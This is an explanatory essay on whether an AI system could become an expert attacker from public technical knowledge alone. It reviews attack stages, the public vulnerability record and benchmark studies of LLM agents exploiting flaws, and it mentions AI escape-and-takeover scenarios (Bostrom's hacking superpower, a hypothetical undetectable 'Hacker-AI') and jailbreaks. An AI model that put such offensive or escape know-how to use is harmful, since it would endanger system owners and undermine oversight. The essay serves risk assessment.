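# Could an AI system become a dangerous hacker from public technical knowledge alone?

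## How software is attacked and how much of that knowledge is public

Hacking means gaining access to or control over a computer system without its owner's permission. An unusually large part of the technical knowledge it requires is public, including the source code of widely used programs, their manuals, catalogues of their known flaws, the fixes for those flaws, and many of the tools that professionals use to probe them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from this kind of text, which is the basis for the claim that a machine with near-perfect recall and quick access to documentation and source code could become an expert attacker with no other resources. How plausible that is depends partly on how attacks work and which of the facts an attacker needs are public.

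### Vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

Large programs contain many mistakes, most of which are merely annoying. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's designers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a stranger's machine. *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, formally defines the term as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or a service stops.

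*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes two sources of weakness besides programming mistakes: features that work as intended but that an attacker can misuse, and errors by users and administrators, such as leaving a default password in place. The difference matters considerably for an AI system that learns by reading, because an unchanged password is a fact about one machine, while a flaw in a popular program is in code that thousands of people may be able to read.

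An attacker who suspects a flaw still has to confirm that it is real and find a way to use it. A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. An exploit can be much harder to produce than a crash, because it has to make the program misbehave in a way that serves the attacker. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems have achieved in vulnerability research, uses the broader term "proof of vulnerability", which includes working exploits. A flaw it classes as validated may therefore be supported by either a proof of concept or an exploit.

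### From a first foothold to the rest of the network

Most organisations run many machines, and an attack usually starts before the attacker breaks into one of them and continues afterwards. The NCSC guide divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as what software it runs, how its network connects to the internet and who works there. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by reaching an online service or sending an email with a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker gains unauthorised access. In the last stage, which the guide calls "affect", the attacker explores the network, takes over more accounts and machines, and carries out the purpose of the attack, such as theft, fraud or sabotage.

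MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which divides the same process into 15 "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact. Most of the 15 concern what happens once the attacker is inside. Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions on a machine, and lateral movement means spreading from that machine to others. Two more tactics supply information that attackers lack when they start. Discovery, which MITRE describes as trying to "figure out your environment", gives them the layout of the network, and credential access is the theft of account names and passwords.

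How much of this an attacker must learn depends on whether they are after a particular victim. According to the NCSC guide, an attacker in an untargeted attack tries as many machines as possible, no matter whose they are, because some will have the weakness the attack exploits. A targeted attack singles out one organisation, and preparing it can take months.

Software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, though they account for a minority of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the telecoms company's summary of its annual study of data breaches, reports that 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, more than started with stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last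 year*, a news report on the same study of more than 22,000 breaches. A hacker who knew everything about software but nothing about people or passwords would therefore lack most of the routes that real attackers used.

### Zero-days, fixes and the delay in installing them

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists and even a careful administrator can't patch it. This makes zero-days valuable, and the NCSC guide put the price of some at hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016. Lbath and colleagues cite an older measurement in which zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw.

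When a well-meaning researcher finds such a flaw, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before the details become public. Some schemes allow longer, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to software makers and gives them 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Ideally, only the finder, the Initiative and the maker know about the flaw during those three or four months.

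Once a flaw is made public, it becomes a known vulnerability, also called an n-day or one-day. The fix, or patch, is a changed version of the software that protects only machines that have installed it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Researchers have had AI systems build exploits from published fixes within hours.

Organisations are slow to install patches. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in an enterprise. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has reliable evidence attackers have used, which are the ones organisations have most reason to fix quickly. The more recent Verizon study looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these vulnerabilities in 2025. It found, CyberScoop reports, that they had fully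 fixed only 26%, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the underlying records, which came from Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected instances were still open, and about 9% (some 47 million) had no prospect of closing soon. Qualys attributes this to growth in the number of instances, which outpaced repairs even though organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days, though this is a different measure from Verizon's 43 days. The explanation is plausible and makes defenders look somewhat better than the headline figures do, but Qualys sells products for managing this problem, so its call for automated patching deserves some caution.

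An attacker with no particular victim in mind often doesn't need secret knowledge, because millions of machines have flaws that anyone can read about.

### What a language model stores, and what an agent adds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the model has the numbers but no copy of the text. It can often reproduce word for word a passage that occurred many times in its training text, but a passage that occurred once may leave little or no trace. The model also has no index of which passages it retained, so it can produce a version number or function name that looks right but is wrong.

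Training text also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff, and a model cannot recall vulnerabilities that became public after it. It therefore helps to distinguish recall, which is using what the model stored in training, from lookup, which is fetching documents or code while working on a task. A system with weak recall and good lookup may have more usable knowledge than one with good recall and weak lookup.

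On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model connected to ordinary software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This cycle may repeat thousands of times. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agents in security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) stress that the model is the core of an agent but not the whole of it. They place the shift from text-only models to agents in the years from 2020 onward, when researchers connected models first to document search and then to other tools.

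The same model can do very different things depending on the tools it has. If an agent runs a program and sees it crash, it learns something that may not be in any document, and it is debatable whether that still counts as working from public knowledge.

### What anyone can read

Most of the public material is source code, the human-readable form of a program. Open-source software, whose source code is published, includes the Linux kernel, the engines of the major web browsers, and the encryption libraries on which most websites rely. Software Heritage (2026), an archive that tries to collect all open-source code, counted more than 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects in its report for 2025, and gave the total as 28 billion in March 2026. Much of this code has no bearing on security, and the archive stores successive versions of a file separately, so the total is a better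 measure of how much there is to read than of how useful it is.

Manuals and technical standards explain how systems are supposed to behave. The organizations that write the internet's core standards publish them for free, and most hardware and software makers put their documentation online.

Known software flaws are also recorded in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It has one record for each vulnerability it lists, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains, and partner organisations around the world, often the makers of the affected products, write the records. A typical record identifies the product and describes the flaw in a few sentences, and many include a severity score from 0 to 10. Lbath and colleagues drew on more than 300,000 records from the past decade, and the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to about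 109,000 for 2026 alone, as of 5 December. Reporting habits distort such totals. For example, the Linux project became a CVE issuer in February 2024 and has since registered thousands of bug fixes that it had applied to older versions of its code.

A CVE record seldom explains how to use the flaw, but other public sources may. For open-source software, anyone can read the code changes that fix the flaw. Researchers and others also publish exploit code. Lbath and colleagues found that the median delay between a record and the first public exploit was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in the years 2020 to 2025.

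ATT&CK covers the parts of an attack that have little to do with any single flaw. For attacks on organisations' networks, the October edition lists 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 842 pieces of software that attackers have used, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE compiles these from observed attacks, largely to help defenders, but attackers can read them just as easily, as they can the rest of the public record.

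The same goes for tools. Security professionals, including the penetration testers whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the results, have built free programs that scan networks for known vulnerabilities and automate other routine steps. The NCSC guide calls these "commodity" capabilities and calls those an attacker develops for a specific purpose "bespoke". Attackers generally try the commodity tools first, according to the guide. Bespoke methods tend to become commodities once someone discovers that they are in use, sometimes within days.

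Finally, security people teach one another in public. They publish research papers and give conference talks, many of which are posted online as video and slides. They also compete in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, and many players later post write-ups of their solutions. These write-ups come closer than manuals or CVE records to showing a skilled person at work.

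### What usually stays private

Many companies keep their source code private. Microsoft does this for most of Windows, as do banks, manufacturers and government departments for software they write for their own use. But anyone who buys a program gets its compiled form, the instructions that the processor runs, which a specialist can study with some effort. If a program runs only on its owner's servers, outsiders get neither the source code nor the compiled form.

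Nobody knows how many unpublished vulnerabilities there are. Governments, criminals and brokers hold some, and software makers and researchers hold others while a fix is on its way. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a given year, which would mean that such secrets tend to last. That estimate dates from when people and older automated tools did the searching, and it may not hold for much longer. In October 2026, for example, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, within six weeks of one another, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

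The largest gap in the public record is target-specific knowledge, the facts about one particular system. For a hospital, these include which version of a program it runs, whether anyone has installed last month's fix, which machines can connect to the one that holds the patient records, and the administrator's password. Textbooks can explain the possibilities and what each would mean, but not which ones are true of a given hospital. Some of these facts leak. The NCSC guide mentions staff who describe their employer's network on a technical support forum, documents whose hidden properties reveal the software that produced them, and systems whose default settings reveal what they are running to anyone who connects. An outsider can find such facts by searching or by contacting the system. Attackers more often learn passwords and the network's internal layout only after getting into the network,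 and both can change the next day.

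## The argument that reading would be enough

Much of an attacker's working knowledge is free to read, so one might conclude that a machine able to read all of it would become an expert attacker. This argument has four premises, and for each there is a finding that would refute it.

1. What an expert attacker needs to know is public. This is false if successful attacks usually turn on facts that nobody published and that the attacker can't do without.
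2. A machine can take in nearly all of it and forget none. This is false if models lose or garble the rarer facts and looking them up doesn't repair the damage.
3. Having the knowledge yields the skill. This is false if a system can answer expert questions about attacks and still fail to carry one out, or if human experts depend on things they have never managed to write down.
4. The attacker needs nothing else. This is false if the same system, with the same documents, succeeds only when it can also run software or see how the target responds.

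The conclusion needs all four premises, so refuting any one of them defeats the argument. The system could still be dangerous, because some of the things it might lack are much easier to supply than others. If it has to test its ideas on a running program, and the program is open source, it needs an ordinary computer and a free download. If it needs a particular administrator's password, more reading is unlikely to help.

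The second premise is also stronger than it has to be, since good lookup can make up for weak recall.

### Four meanings of "alone"

Whether knowledge alone would be enough depends on what the system may do besides remember. Under the strictest definition, it can only recall what it learned in training, which stops at the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and gives a cutoff of June, so neither model could recall a flaw that became public in July or August. Under a looser definition, the system can also look things up, which closes that gap. Under both definitions, it can only read and can't run anything.

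The third meaning adds local testing, in which the system may install its own copy of the software and check its guesses there. The loosest meaning adds live access, which lets the system interact with the actual target.

An invented example about baking shows how much this matters. Ines has read every book about bread but has never baked. She has to write a recipe that a friend will follow exactly, and only once, in a holiday cottage Ines has never seen.

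If she works from memory, she writes a sensible recipe for an ordinary oven, but the cottage has a newer model with a differently marked dial, and the loaf burns. If she can look things up, she finds the oven's manual and corrects the temperature, but her books tell her to stop kneading when the dough "feels right", and she doesn't know how long that takes. If she can buy the same oven and bake forty loaves at home, she learns how long to knead and writes a recipe that works in any oven of that model in good condition. But the cottage's oven has a worn door seal and runs cool. No book mentions this fault and her own oven doesn't have it, so only someone who sees a pale first loaf in that kitchen will know to bake the second one for longer.

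Ines couldn't bake a good loaf in that cottage from memory alone. With the manual, she might get lucky. Practice at home would give her a recipe that works in most cottages with that oven, though not in this one, and a second try on the spot would solve that problem. But if a thousand friends follow the recipe in a thousand kitchens and she needs only a few dozen good loaves, the manual may be enough. An attacker who doesn't care whose machines they get into is in much the same position.

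Every attack eventually sends something to its target, so in a trivial sense reading is never enough. Live access matters because the target's replies let the attacker correct wrong guesses. The original claim covers only reading documentation and source code. Local testing is a fair extension of it, because open-source software is as public as its manual. Success with live access is much weaker evidence for the claim, since some of the information the system used may have come from the target.

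### The advocates

The best-known name for the conclusion, the hacking "superpower", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he listed hacking among six "superpowers", tasks at which an advanced machine might far outdo humanity. A machine with this superpower could escape the computer its makers had confined it to, steal money or take over infrastructure. Bostrom defined the superpower by what the machine can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. The route he stressed was self-improvement, since a machine good enough at making itself more intelligent could then acquire the other abilities it lacked. The book therefore explains why the conclusion would matter, but it does little to support the premise that reading yields skill.

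Forum posts about a hypothetical "Hacker-AI" describe the mechanics in more detail. Their author assumes no general superintelligence, only skilled people who want to automate slow and tedious work. The imagined tool takes compiled programs apart to find flaws, steals encryption keys, hides from every method of detection and resists removal, perhaps so well that the first such tool could shut out all later ones. The claims that it would be undetectable and permanent are conjecture. Much of the case rests on the fact that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs only one, which is a good reason to worry about automated attacks in general. But the tool learns partly by local testing, running code in a simulated machine and watching what happens, so it doesn't learn from reading alone.

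Cho (2026), in *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, offers a formal argument. Cho treats the target as a state machine. At any moment the system is in some state $s$, which covers everything in its memory and on its disk, and a fixed rule $g$ turns that state and an input $w$ into a new state and an output:

$$g(s, w) = (s', o)$$

The attacker is a policy, a procedure that takes all the outputs so far and produces the next input. A successful attack is any sequence of inputs that drives the system from its starting state into one the attacker wants. Inputs and outputs are strings of symbols, and the policy can be written as one too, since any procedure a computer can follow has a finite description. Cho concludes from this that every hacking task reduces to manipulating symbols. A large enough language model can in principle approximate any computable rule for continuing a string, so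 for any given hacker, some setting of the model's parameters would make it behave like that hacker.

The reduction is a useful reply to anyone who thinks hacking requires something no program could have, but it shows little more than that. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on public text would find them. The same proof would cover accountancy, or any other job that someone does by following a computable procedure through a keyboard. Cho is fairly modest about this and describes the paper's real question as what hacking is, structurally, rather than whether language models will master it.

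The notation also helps show when reading isn't enough, a point Cho doesn't pursue. Suppose the attacker knows both the rule $g$ and the starting state $s_0$. The attacker can then, in principle, calculate the outputs instead of watching them, and the whole policy reduces to one sequence of inputs prepared in advance. Public source code supplies a good deal of $g$ but not $s_0$, which includes the passwords and settings of one particular machine. The attacker doesn't need to know $s_0$ if some input works from every likely starting state. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess or see the outputs. Cho's definition of a policy gives the attacker those outputs at every step, which amounts to live access, so the theorem isn't about reading alone.

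A fourth argument comes from an online dispute over the limits of superintelligence. One participant argued that no machine could do certain tasks because the calculations would take too long, such as guessing a person's password on the first try from a log of their chats. Someone replied that such a proof covers only one way of doing the task. An intelligent attacker would look for something the proof left out, such as a bug in the system that checks the password. Even if that system's code were secret, the machine would probably have read the code of many similar systems.

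The original poster answered that some tasks are impossible, and that "it would think of something else" can't be the response every time a specific plan fails. I think both points are fair, and they answer different questions.

A proof about one route does not apply to the others, but anyone who claims that another route exists still needs evidence for it. The claim about reading also depends on what the other route requires. Any careful reader may be able to find a flaw in a public program, whereas tricking an employee into revealing a password requires contact with the employee.

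### Expertise, feedback and the first sceptics

The third premise, that knowledge yields skill, is partly a claim about how expertise develops, which psychologists have studied in people for decades. Kaj Sotala reviewed their work in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016. His account, drawn from the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, is that experts differ from novices in their mental representations, the internal models they use to judge what a situation means, what to expect next and which details to ignore. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to do, while a novice reasons laboriously through the options and often does badly because they don't know what is relevant.

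People build these representations through practice, and practice works only with feedback. Sotala cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of experts across professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while stock brokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed badly. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Klein similarly concluded in 2009 that trustworthy intuition requires stable relationships between cues and outcomes, together with prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

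By these standards, looking for flaws in a program on one's own computer is a very good skill to become expert in. The program follows fixed rules, the searcher can try thousands of times, and a crash is hard to misread. Moving quietly through a company's network is more like the analyst's job, since an intruder may never learn what gave them away. Reading alone provides neither kind of feedback. A language model gets constant feedback when it trains on text, but that feedback is about whether it predicted the next words, not whether an attack would have worked.

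Sotala nonetheless concludes that AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. He argues that a machine could keep track of far more factors than a person can and follow several lines of thought at once. His best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. The top amateurs, known as superforecasters, mostly had no special expertise in the subjects, yet their predictions were more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They were also better at predicting events 300 days ahead than the other participants were at 100 days.

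The superforecasters' results give some support to the idea that public information plus better reasoning can beat secret information, but the superforecasters also got feedback. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, they saw many of their predictions succeed or fail, and their error score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. A forecaster can also score well by being right on average, while an exploit that is nearly right usually does nothing.

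The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that small uncertainties grow as one predicts further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, and that this puts a limit on useful intelligence. Weather forecasts are the standard example. Sotala replies that humans may be far below any such limit, and that a subject can become more predictable as the tools for studying it improve, as the weather did.

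Lawrence's objection applies more strongly to some hacking targets than to others. A single program on a known machine is far more predictable than the weather, and it often responds the same way to the same input. A working network has staff who install updates, change passwords and notice odd behaviour, so a plan made entirely in advance becomes less reliable with every step.

### What would count as dangerous

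A system could be an expert by some academic standard and still pose little threat. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, starts from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or severe economic damage from data breaches. Developers can then work out which tools, skills and resources such an attack requires, and which attackers, from novices to the most advanced groups, already have them.

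OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them with no human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level.

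OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the British government's AI Security Institute considers its own test results to support that rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the models had their safeguards off, had no security team to evade and got a head start from a setup error.

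The Critical threshold lets a model get its results by any means, including running software, probing the target and seeing how it responds, so the rating doesn't show what a model could do from reading alone. The threshold is also high. A system that could only exploit published flaws on unpatched machines would fall short of it, but could still do a great deal of damage because there are so many such machines.

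By contrast, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, is specifically about cyberattacks. They cover helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them develop new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law and which sorts models into tiers of capability.

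Anthropic's safeguards give some idea of which abilities it worries about. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, and Fable, the generally available version, blocks many cybersecurity tasks. The system card states that Fable will still look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. This is the cyber task closest to pure reading, and defenders need it as much as attackers do.

Another way to judge danger is by what a system adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it provides something that isn't already widely available, or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that found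 it before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners find it too.

This test suits the claim about public knowledge particularly well. A system that knows only public information can't reveal secrets, so any danger would have to come from making expertise easier to get, or from working out something from the public record that nobody had noticed.

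Test scores measure only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives partial information about frequency. It doesn't show whether criminals will adopt the technique, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. It also doesn't show how much harm would follow, which depends on who adopts the technique and whether it lets them do something new.

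Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, even though language models write fluent phishing emails. Another group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that year, after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models. The inference is reasonable, but counts of reported attacks can't show whether the attacks became more convincing.

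Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested chat assistants on 100 realistic questions an attacker might ask. The models usually complied and their answers were moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk from this use to be moderate. None of the questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. The result also covers only assistants that answer one question at a time, as people used them in early 2025. An agent that runs commands for hours is a different hazard, and under their framework it needs new estimates of both frequency and harm.

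## What recall and lookup add

One way to measure how much a piece of information helps an attacker is to run the same agent on the same flaws with and without it. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, using 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software set up on isolated machines. Their agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 87% of the flaws when it could read their public descriptions and 7% when it could not.

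### A small experiment and its critics

Those percentages represent 13 flaws and 1 flaw. The agent got five tries at each flaw, and the 87% counts every flaw it exploited at least once. Single tries succeeded 40% of the time. With so few flaws, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 60% to 98% for the higher figure and from almost zero to 32% for the lower one. The intervals don't overlap, so the descriptions made a real difference to this agent on these flaws. The descriptions might matter less elsewhere, because Fang and colleagues could test only flaws they managed to reproduce in open-source programs, and a flaw that is easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit. The other nine models they tried exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions.

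The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 both find the flaws and exploit them. Without them, it still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* quotes the abstract of a later paper on flaws that nobody had described to the agent. According to the abstract, a single agent struggles to explore many possible flaws and to plan far ahead, and the researchers got better results from a team of agents.

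In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security specialist Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, and the official record of each flaw linked to them. He also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw with no search tool, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He thought the experiment showed a clever way of finding and running other people's code. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt and did not release the agent's code or output, so outsiders can't check whether the agent copied public exploits.

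This is a serious objection to the idea that GPT-4 worked out the exploits for itself. It weakens the claim about public knowledge much less, since a published exploit is also public knowledge. If Rohlf is right, the description served mainly as a search term, and the jump from 1 flaw to 13 measures the value of lookup.

### Four levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a hundred times as many flaws. It used 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. All are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. The agent has to produce a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw, not a working exploit. An automatic check runs the input on the versions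 of the program from just before and just after the fix, and the attempt succeeds only if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't.

At level 0, the agent gets only the source code from before the fix. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers the program was running when it crashed. Level 3 adds the fix itself and the repaired code. The agent can test inputs locally and see what happens at every level, so the levels differ only in the information provided.

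GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and 9.4% with the description, and its score rose substantially again at levels 2 and 3. The description is only about two dozen words long, but it narrows a large search. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, while the median fix changes 7 lines. Picking out one line among 387,491 takes about 19 yes-or-no answers ($\log_2 387{,}491 \approx 18.6$), and a sentence that gives the flaw's type and rough location supplies many of them.

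The score at level 0 understates what the agent can find. If the agent crashes the program through a flaw other than the intended one, the repaired version usually crashes too, so the attempt fails the check. A real attacker wouldn't need to find a particular flaw. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only the code for the current versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common.

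Factors other than missing information also limited these agents. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the description of each flaw, but succeeded only around 10% of the time when the reference input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for about two-thirds of the flaws. Programs with these flaws tend to require elaborately structured input, which the agent has to get right before it can reach the flaw. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it reasoned at length with the same information.

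Newer systems score much higher than that 22%, which was the best result in the original study. Tech Jack Solutions, which collects published scores, lists 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a reference page on the test, gives 88.45% for a Microsoft system called MDASH in May. Both systems had the description. Level 1 of the test is therefore becoming less useful for distinguishing the best systems, a problem that Epoch AI also noticed in many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. These scores show that a strong agent can usually turn a public description into a crash, but they don't show how well it would do without one.

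### Starting from the code alone

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for that case. Its benchmark has two settings and covers 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the easier setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and the crash report, and has to write a fix. In the harder one, it gets only the code and the tools to build and run it, and has to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. Agents had 90 minutes and $10 worth of computing per task, except in one extra run without the cost limit.

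| Model | Fixed the flaw, given the crash | Found, triggered and fixed any flaw from code alone | Found, triggered and fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The comparison is imperfect because the harder setting both removes information and adds work. But the scores for each stage show where the agents failed. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of the tasks and went on to produce an acceptable fix in 65.9%, so nearly all of its failures were failures to trigger a crash.

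The last column is the closest thing to an update of GPT-4.1's 3.5%, although it uses a different set of flaws and the agent also has to write a fix. The second-to-last column is more relevant to an attacker who can choose which flaws to target. Neither column shows that the agent could have turned its crash into an exploit.

Opus 4.6's two rows suggest that more spending can partly make up for a missing description. Without the spending limit, its score from code alone rose from 37.9% to 62.6%, while its score when given the crash barely changed. An agent without a hint can use the extra money to search for longer, whereas a hint makes that search unnecessary. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 82.3% with the crash and 19.2% without it on an earlier set of 615 tasks. If the two sets are about equally hard, the newer model was hardly better at using good information but scored roughly twice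 as high without it.

### What a fix gives away

Fixes are probably the most useful public documents for an attacker who wants to exploit machines that haven't installed them yet. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from a fix. They used 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, which is the core of Android and of the operating system on many servers. The flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so researchers had already exploited all of them. For each flaw, the agent received the fix, the code from just before the fix and a virtual machine to test on, but no internet access.

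The stronger of two configurations, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, produced a working proof of concept for 56 of the 100. The average attempt took 19 minutes and cost about $4. With repeated runs, the total rose to 64 and then stopped rising.

Programmers attach a message to each fix explaining what they changed. When Pu and colleagues removed these messages but left the changed code, the stronger agent's success rate dropped from 56% to 39%, and a weaker configuration's rate dropped from 47% to 36%. The stronger agent did equally well without the messages on the 13 fixes whose messages didn't mention a problem that anyone could trigger. Its rate fell by 19 percentage points on the 79 fixes whose messages mentioned such a problem without explaining how to trigger it, and by 25 points on the 8 whose messages gave the steps. Removing the debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting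 its memory, lowered the same agent's rate by only one point, though the agent could still run its attempts and see whether the kernel crashed.

A fix can also mislead an agent. In one case, the changed code and its message referred to only one kind of data structure, but the damage occurred in a related kind. In every configuration, the agent targeted the structure named in the fix and never triggered the flaw. Access to a document also helps only if the agent realises that it should read it. In another case, every agent had the source code containing the missing fact, but only one configuration opened the relevant part.

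A proof of concept for a kernel flaw is not yet an exploit, but Anthropic has also tested whether a model can build exploits for Firefox. Mythos Preview built 8 exploits from 18 recent security fixes to the browser, with no human help, and each ran code of the attacker's choosing. Anthropic contrasts this with a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The comparison is rough at best, because those delays depended on attackers' priorities as well as their skill.

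These agents could all run software. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing reading alone. They asked 17 models to draft exploits for 68 known vulnerabilities, using increasingly full sets of public records. The smallest set contained only a description of the vulnerability. The next added its catalogue number, which contains no technical information and can help only a model that remembers something about that number. Larger sets added structured data from the National Vulnerability Database, then security advisories and related material from the code-hosting site GitHub.

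All the models improved as the records grew. Adding the database's structured data helped substantially, but the gains levelled off after that. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 17 points out of 26 on flaws that let an attacker run commands. However, nobody ran the draft exploits. Another model graded them against published exploits and gave some of the points for safety and documentation, so we can't tell from the scores how many would have worked.

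Chen and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge into a small model, with 8 billion parameters, by training it further on more than 4,500 vulnerabilities with exploits that a stronger model had cleaned up and explained. Its average rose from 6.6 to 9.4 on flaws that let an attacker run commands, but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on a simpler kind that exposes files. Training on thousands of worked examples evidently doesn't produce a general skill, at least in a model this small.

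### How much of the success is memory

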